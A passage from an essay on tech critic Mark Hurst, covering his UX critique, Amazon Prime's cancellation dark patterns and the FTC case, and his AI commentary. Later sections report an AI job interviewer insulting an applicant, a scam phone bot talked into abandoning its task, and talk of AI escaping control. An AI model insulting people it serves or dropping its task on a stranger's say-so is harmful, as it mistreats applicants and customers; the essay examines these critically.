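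On 8 February 2021 Hurst spent the hour on a piece of technology he likes, the comment board that had been busy during his first show. He and Freedman switched it off for the evening, talked about how the station runs it, and took emails instead. Ken Garson, who built the board and launched it in 2007, wrote that he had insisted on letting people post without logging in. In his experience, logins slowed a community's growth and didn't solve the problem of abuse.

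Several of the emails, collected in WFMU's *Techtonic with Mark Hurst* (2021), came from people who had made lasting friends on the board, and one had found a partner. Another listener said the station could easily exploit the comments in the way *Techtonic* complains about every week, but doesn't.

That comparison supports Hurst's case better than another attack on Facebook would. The technology is much the same, but different people run it for different reasons. The arrangement may not work for millions of people, since WFMU's board is small enough for the station's manager to deal with troublemakers himself. Even there, one lonely listener wrote that nobody ever said hello to him, and another had resented the limit on comments.

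### "User exploitation"

Hurst had been criticising technology companies on the radio for more than three years when he published *Why I'm losing faith in UX* on 28 January 2021. The essay explains a change of mind that had already happened, although its title suggests it was still under way.

Hurst divided the history of UX into three periods. From 1997 to 2007, companies in retail, finance, healthcare and travel paid for research into what their customers needed, and they profited from it. The financial crisis of 2008 then sent people from Wall Street to Silicon Valley with a "get rich quick" mentality, and until 2018 executives trusted data and algorithms and listened less and less to their designers. In the third period, which was still going on when he wrote, the largest companies had turned the profession against the people it was meant to serve, and he renamed UX "user exploitation".

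His best evidence for the middle period is a conversation he had in 2014, after giving a talk about *Customers Included* at a large travel company. The company's designers took him aside and said they could do the research and recommend improvements, but asked what would happen if their leaders told them to do something else. "We're lying to our users," one of them told him. Executives regularly ordered designs meant to mislead, apparently because they raised profits. Hurst thinks he answered that the last section of his book dealt with internal politics. He later decided that the designers had been right to doubt him, because no book or workshop would change who had power in the company.

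For the third period he chose Amazon Prime, a subscription that gives customers fast delivery and other benefits. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *You can log out, but you can never leave* (2021) had described six pages that subscribers had to go through to cancel, each of which nudged them to stay. Hurst thought one page with one link would be enough. Amazon told Fortune (2021) that the process gave "a full view of the benefits and services members are canceling", which might justify one page but hardly six.

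Hurst wrote that the pages were full of dark patterns, which are designs that mislead users into choices that serve the company. Harry Brignull, an expert on deceptive design, coined the term in 2010, according to Star-Advertiser's *Consumer groups target Amazon Prime’s cancellation process*. In Amazon's checkout, for example, shoppers who did not want to join Prime had to press a button that said "No, I don't want Free Shipping", although they were refusing a paid subscription.

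The three periods are too neat. Hurst mentions that AOL made national news in 2006 for refusing to let a customer cancel, which puts the same abuse inside his golden era. He gives no evidence that financiers caused the decline. He also blames the shift for New York's unusable vaccine websites, arguing that the best designers were busy exploiting people elsewhere, but public websites can be bad for many reasons. The essay does establish the narrower point that Amazon, which had built its reputation on customer experience, was now using design to keep people paying for something they were trying to cancel.

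### Was it design that failed him?

The design writer Scott Berkun replied in *How To Put Faith in Design* that UX is a set of skills, like carpentry, and so not something a person can lose faith in. In Berkun's view, Hurst had lost his faith that predatory corporations would do the right thing, and he should never have had it. Companies hire designers to help them make money. Car makers resisted seat belts for years, and Berkun saw no reason to expect better of technology companies.

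Berkun is right that the same skills can make a checkout easy or a cancellation hard. But Hurst was writing about the work designers are paid to do, and a designer might well lose faith in the profession if the best-paid jobs all involved working against users. Hurst was also less naive about companies than Berkun suggests, having already told Grossman that good design depended mostly on politics and the chief executive.

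Berkun also argued that Amazon's customers were happy. The company was among the five most loved and respected brands in the United States, and people cared more about low prices, two-day delivery and easy returns than about anything a designer was likely to improve. This is a good argument against the belief that bad design drives customers away, but it does little to defend the cancellation process, because someone can love the deliveries and still be angry at paying for another month by mistake. Berkun himself points out that a person can enjoy a product while being exploited by it.

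Curt Arledge of the design agency Viget gave a more cheerful reply in *How We've Avoided UX Disillusionment*. He agreed that many experienced designers were unhappy, but blamed a shift towards producing polished screens quickly, with less research into what to build. He thought an agency could avoid this because clients come to it with larger questions. He admitted that he was also advertising jobs at Viget, but his article is a useful reminder that much of the profession did not work for Amazon or deceive anyone.

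### What regulators did about Prime

On the day the Norwegian report came out, 17 consumer groups took up the case, according to TACD, a network of European and American consumer organisations. The European Commission and national authorities followed with their own action that April. In July 2022 Amazon agreed to let subscribers in the EU and the wider European Economic Area cancel in two clicks, with a clear cancel button, according to the European Commission's *Amazon Prime changes its cancellation practices to comply with EU consumer rules* (2022).

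The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023, accusing it of signing people up for Prime without their consent and obstructing those who wanted to leave. Quartz reported that American subscribers had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), executives slowed or rejected simpler designs because these would have hurt profits.

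The lawsuit produced better evidence on Hurst's question than either he or Berkun had in 2021. Prime cancellations fell by 14% in 2017 after Amazon introduced the longer cancellation process, according to Tech.co's *Amazon “Sabotaged” User Attempts to Cancel Prime, FTC Alleges*. Other things may have contributed, but if the process caused even half of the fall, making the experience worse was good for business, contrary to the belief on which Hurst had founded Creative Good.

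Some of Amazon's designers had objected. Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices* quotes the complaint's account of a meeting at which they asked Neil Lindsay, a senior executive, about dark patterns in the sign-up process. Lindsay answered that people who joined without realising it would see what a great programme Prime was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with that. The account closely resembles what the travel company's designers told Hurst. It also supports Berkun's view that people above the designers made the important decisions, and fits less well with Hurst's picture of a UX department working to deceive its users.

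In September 2025 Amazon settled for $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unwillingly or had trouble leaving. The company did not admit guilt, as Axios' *How to get a refund from the Amazon Prime FTC settlement* (2025) notes, but it had to provide a plain button for declining Prime and make cancelling as easy as signing up. The Norwegian Consumer Council presented the settlement as a result of its report. The report's influence is clearer in Europe, where the Commission acted on the consumer groups' complaint, than in the American case, which was also about enrolment.

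Hurst had ended his essay by offering Creative Good's help to any team that still wanted to serve its users. Berkun had advised designers to gain influence or change jobs. His essay mentioned regulation only in passing, and he called for more of it in a note he added after feedback on the omission. Yet regulation is what changed Prime. By September 2026, Amazon had refunded over $845 million. The FTC expects payments to continue until April 2027 under a revised order that raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 a person. The full $2.5 billion equals about three weeks of Amazon's income from subscriptions, which Fortune (2025) put at more than $44 billion a year.

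## What does he do now, and what does he say about AI?

Hurst no longer presents Creative Good as a consultancy. In November 2026 its home page listed his newsletter, a members' forum, the to-do list, news and videos of Gel, and *Techtonic*, but no advice for companies. The latest column, dated 6 November, was about the US midterm elections, which Hurst thought showed that "growth at any cost" can be defeated.

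The weekly newsletter is free, but Hurst asks readers who want to support his work to become members. Their fees help pay for it, much as donations help pay for WFMU. Members can also use the forum, where they discuss the week's column, tech news, books and games.

The forum runs on Discourse, open-source software that anyone can inspect and run. A group that falls out with its hosting company can move its discussions elsewhere, which a Facebook group can't easily do. According to Gel's website, Hurst wants this community to stay off Silicon Valley's platforms and rely on email, the forum and meetings in person. He makes exceptions for Good Todo, which has an iPhone app, and *Techtonic*, which is in Apple's podcast directory. In 2024, though, his show notes on WFMU's website listed an open feed first and kept the Apple link for people who "have to use a Big Tech podcast app". This seems a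 sensible compromise, since many of the people he wants to persuade still use those apps.

He has also published Good Reports, a guide to alternatives for readers who want to stop using Big Tech products. It has the same name as the research company that sold his 1998 study of online shops. The home page did not list the guide among his projects in November 2026.

### Gel at the roller rink

After the pandemic, with Gel still suspended, Hurst noticed what he calls "green shoots", people making good things again, with or without technology. Several were in the Hudson Valley, north of New York City. According to Chronogram, the idea of a new Gel came up in a conversation with Stephanie Bauman and Bjorn Quenemoen of the popcorn company BjornQorn, who had attended the earlier conferences. They suggested Skate Time, a roller rink in Accord, New York, that they had helped revive.

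In *Big announcement* (2026), Hurst told readers that the event he was announcing might be the most important he had ever put together. He listed tech monopolies, authoritarianism, surveillance and "threats from AI" among the reasons to meet. He didn't say what the threats from AI were, beyond blaming platforms run by "oligarchs with unchecked power".

The conference took place on 2 and 3 October 2026. The speakers included Rocío Salceda, who founded a repair café in East Harlem where neighbours mend one another's appliances and clothes for free, and Janet Vertesi, who helps people replace the dominant operating systems and platforms. After Friday's lunch, everyone went on one assigned outing, such as a mindfulness walk at a mountain resort or a visit to a collective of neon artists. In the evening they could skate while the resort's president, Eric Gullickson, played with his band, the Dirt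 Surfers. On Saturday morning they discussed what to do next in small groups and finished at noon, according to Gel's *Schedule*.

Tickets cost $350, less than the early price in 2003, and some students and artists could pay $75. Hurst hoped for 100 to 150 people, less than half the 2010 audience. According to the conference's page on Gel's website, the event "went great," but the page gives no attendance figure.

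Before the event, Hurst told Chronogram he loved that "a little conference at a roller-skating rink can defeat Silicon Valley". He seems to have meant that people would talk to each other without a company's software in between, which he thinks the companies want to prevent. A day and a half at a roller rink can do that for the people who come, but it does the companies almost no harm, and people who pay to attend probably agreed with Hurst already. He also hoped, more modestly, that they would go home with a useful idea or a new friendship, and he wants Gel to become an annual event in the valley.

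### A normal technology with the wrong owners

On 16 November 2026, Hurst was a guest on the Plutopia News Network podcast with hosts Jon Lebkowsky, Scoop Sweeney and Wendy Grossman. According to their summary, he uses AI himself in a limited way, for searches that he checks against original sources. This is a good habit, because an invented fact won't be in the source. It protects him less against omissions, since he can't check a source that the AI didn't return.

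He also expects AI to last. He told the hosts that it would run on people's own computers and be "a normal technology like anything else". He did not think anyone would thank Sam Altman of OpenAI or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta for it. He said their names would "live in infamy" once people understood what the two had been willing to do to everyone else to get richer. He hoped people would have AI under "a different system", with different leaders.

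The hosts' summary adds three other concerns: people's dependence on chatbots, the environmental cost, and a speculative bubble in AI investment. Running AI locally would help with some of this. A question typed into a program on a laptop doesn't have to go to a company's data centre, so the company can't store it or use it to profile the person who asked. But training a capable model still takes a large data centre and a lot of money, and the laptop's owner would control only how the model is used, not how it was made. People can also depend on a chatbot on their own computer just as much as on one in a data centre.

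Hurst gave an example of dependence in his show notes of 28 September, where he summarised an interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang said that children were forgetting their multiplication tables and that he didn't know his address or phone number, and he was fine with all of it. But people stopped memorising phone numbers when their phones began to store them, long before chatbots.

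The notes for Hurst's show of 23 September 2024 cite a Guardian estimate that emissions from data centres owned by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple might be 7.62 times the official figure. The estimate is a serious criticism of the companies' accounting, but it is weaker evidence about AI because those data centres also handle email, photos and the companies' other services. The notes also cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres would need 160% more power by 2030, which is more relevant to Hurst's worry about AI's growth.

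That show was called "What if no one wants AI?", and Hurst opened by claiming that "the AI bubble is ready to pop". He was still warning about the bubble two years later. His evidence included a study in which people were less willing to buy a television or a vacuum cleaner when the description mentioned AI. He also cited a news story about a $10,000 "smart" basketball hoop in a Manhattan park. A week after its launch, it was showing a "no internet connection" alert while two friends played at the ordinary hoops nearby.

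These examples support his complaint that companies were adding AI to things that didn't need it, but they don't show that nobody wants AI. Two of his listeners wrote on the comment board that evening that they had found it useful. One had a hard question about web pages that a chatbot explained after a search engine hadn't helped. The other wrote the official minutes for a municipal board and found Zoom's automatic transcripts "hugely helpful", though she still didn't think AI was worth keeping.

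At Plutopia, Lebkowsky suggested that useful AI might outlast a collapse in inflated expectations. Hurst also said that the technology "is going to be with us". He saw something similar after the dot-com crash, when people kept shopping online. He objects to the people who own AI now, and a crash might not remove them, because the largest companies can usually survive one more easily than smaller competitors.

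### Collecting failures

On the radio, Hurst often argues against AI by collecting examples of it going wrong, mostly found by other people. *Listening to AI voices make no sense* (Hurst, 2026) collects material for the 7 September show. In one video, three AIs try to count to 100 together. In another, the YouTuber Kitboga persuades a scammer's AI caller that it works for the supermarket Piggly Wiggly and has to say "oink oink oink" endlessly. The notes also cover a Kentucky middle school that sent pupils home on the first day of term with AI-generated materials, including a map that labelled Kentucky "Venecky".

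Three weeks later Hurst devoted a show, *Let's all ridicule AI* (2026), to mockery. In the notes he wrote that ridicule sometimes seemed like the only reasonable response, and he linked to comedians and academics who were doing it too. He also included more serious news. In internal Microsoft documents, unsealed in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, the company's director of applied science warned that taking news articles to train AI was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history". New Jersey had fined a Microsoft-linked data centre $1.1 million after an investigation found dozens of generators without permits. The news site 404 Media had reported that Meta was testing phone calls supposedly made by its AI agent, Muse, but actually made by people in a call centre.

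A single example can prove that something happened, which is often sufficient when the question is how a company behaved. If a data centre ran generators without permits, that is no more acceptable because other data centres had permits. The Microsoft documents are especially useful to Hurst because the warning came from inside the company, although the press got the extracts through the news organisations suing Microsoft.

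One example proves much less about what AI can do. A map with "Venecky" on it shows that an image generator can produce nonsense labels, and that nobody at the school checked the map properly before handing it out. It doesn't show how often the same program gets a map right, or whether a better one would make the mistake. People post the funniest failures and Hurst picks from those, so even a hundred of them would be very little evidence of how often AI fails. A scammer's phone bot also probably isn't the best AI available. To find out what AI can do, someone would have to choose the tasks in advance and count the successes as well as the failures.

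The failures matter to anyone who has to rely on these systems. If a stranger can make a bot abandon its job by telling it that it works in a supermarket, a company shouldn't give that bot access to customers' accounts, however well it handles other calls. The school needed only one person to check the map. Hurst is most convincing when he uses examples like these to ask why a company or a school used a system before anyone had tested it.

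Causes are harder to establish from a list of links. The notes for Hurst's *Radio is the future, feat. Lori Emerson* (2026), broadcast on 23 November, list reports of outages at Microsoft, at Apple and in a classified US government network, followed by a piece in which the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that AI "appears to be partly responsible". That may be true, but the Wired article about Microsoft that Hurst also links to is a warning about relying on a single company's systems, a danger that would exist without AI. Jason Koebler of 404 Media blamed AI in part, but also a long campaign against human expertise and labour. A reader who skims the list could easily conclude that AI had caused all three outages.

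### The angry interviewer

In his Creative Good column of 30 October 2026, *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, Hurst drew a much larger conclusion from a single video. The column grew out of a Halloween edition of *Techtonic*, on which he told "monster stories" about technology over an old album of haunted-house sounds. The other stories included one about AI avatars performing a comedian's stolen jokes on YouTube and one in which he accused Google of illegally cutting down a quarter of a million trees in Finland.

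The video came from a TikTok user called The Dreadful Studio, who answered an AI job interviewer in gibberish. Tangermann (2026) reported on it for the news site Futurism in *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying*. The interviewer, a realistic avatar of a woman, said it had asked about his qualifications for a management job, "not for a string of random words". It then told him he was wasting its time and was either having a breakdown or unable to speak English. One viewer noticed that the avatar smiled attentively whenever he spoke and scowled as soon as he stopped.

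Hurst compared this with older systems, which returned an error message or apologised when they couldn't understand input. In a clip he had played on 7 September, another AI interviewer simply repeated a candidate's nonsense back to him. *Man Pretends to Hallucinate in Job Interview With an AI Bot* (Wilkins, 2026), published by Futurism, probably describes the same clip. Now, Hurst wrote, "machines are programmed to actively show contempt for humans" who don't do what the machines' owners want. He took the scowl as a sign that "trillion-dollar companies" felt safe in reminding people that they have no power.

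Nothing in the video connects the avatar interviewer to Google, Meta or the other companies that Hurst blames at the end of the column. Hurst doesn't name the company that made it or the employer using it, and Tangermann's description of the exchange doesn't either.

The angry lines didn't have to be scripted, either. A language model, the kind of AI that produces such replies, composes them as it goes, using patterns from a vast amount of human writing. It could have produced angry replies because a human interviewer who heard only gibberish might well lose patience. The avatar's expressions could come from separate software that matches the face to the words. Still, companies usually train their chatbots to be polite, so the anger suggests that somebody asked for a harsher character. That could have been the company that made the interviewer, the employer, or the man who posted the video.

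The last possibility is plausible because people do stage such videos. On 12 October a New York influencer posted one in which an AI recruiter interviews an AI "representative" he sent in his place. It had almost four million views when Bored Panda's *Man's Clever Trick After Realizing His Job Interviewer Was AI* reported that he had set up the scenario himself, including the job he was supposed to have. This doesn't show that The Dreadful Studio staged its video, but a viewer can't tell from the video alone.

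Hurst's explanation also lacks a motive. A company that sells AI interviewers has little to gain from one that insults applicants, since the employers who buy it want people to apply. With Amazon Prime, the motive was obvious, and the FTC had evidence of what executives had said and decided. To show that somebody designed the interviewer to treat applicants with contempt, Hurst would need similar evidence, such as the instructions its makers gave it. His case would also be stronger if several unconnected applicants had received the same angry responses.

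If the interview was real, the company can still be criticized, more modestly, for putting a system in front of job applicants without making sure it stayed civil when it couldn't understand them. An applicant with a speech impairment or a poor microphone could get the same treatment as the joker, and would have a much better reason to be upset. The company would be responsible for that even if no one intended it. Hurst comes close to this point when he writes that the machines are "not really possessed" and that people designed them to behave as they do.

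### Could AI escape human control?

Hurst has said very little about whether AI could escape human control or threaten human survival, although he has given the subject airtime. On 20 April 2020, in the second month of Covid lockdowns, he interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord about *The Precipice*, a book on the risks of human extinction and other permanent catastrophes, including AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. On the comment board, preserved by WFMU, Hurst told listeners that he found the part about pandemics the scariest.

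When a listener asked whether people could just pull the plug on an AI, Hurst replied "let's hope". Another asked, seriously, whether the *Terminator* films were a premonition. Hurst answered that he saw "other risks from AI-related companies", and told the listener to look at the economy, "not so much shape-shifting time-traveling robots". He was chatting while the interview played, and his answer dismissed the plot of a film without ruling out a loss of control.

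Since then he has covered AI in war. The 2024 show ended with an article about the possible use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. An AI could contribute to a nuclear disaster while doing exactly what a government had asked of it. In February 2025, according to WFMU, his guest was Daniel Wunderer, director of the documentary *Flash Wars*.

His notes for the September 2026 show on ridicule have a short section on "those rogue AIs" that were "breaking out and wreaking havoc". It includes a Bluesky joke in which the head of Burger King announces that the burgers have "gone rogue again" and given people E. coli. The point is that a company shouldn't talk about its own product as if the company had nothing to do with it. Hurst then links to an article by the journalist Karl Bode, who calls the press's obsession with an AI doomsday a "misdirection" from the collapse of the regulators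 who are supposed to protect the public.

Hurst evidently enjoyed the joke, which fits his habit of blaming the owners. The joke doesn't show that rogue AI is harmless, since contaminated burgers make people ill whoever is responsible. Hurst quoted Bode's argument without adding his own opinion, and he does not appear to have published a view on whether AI could escape human control or endanger human survival.
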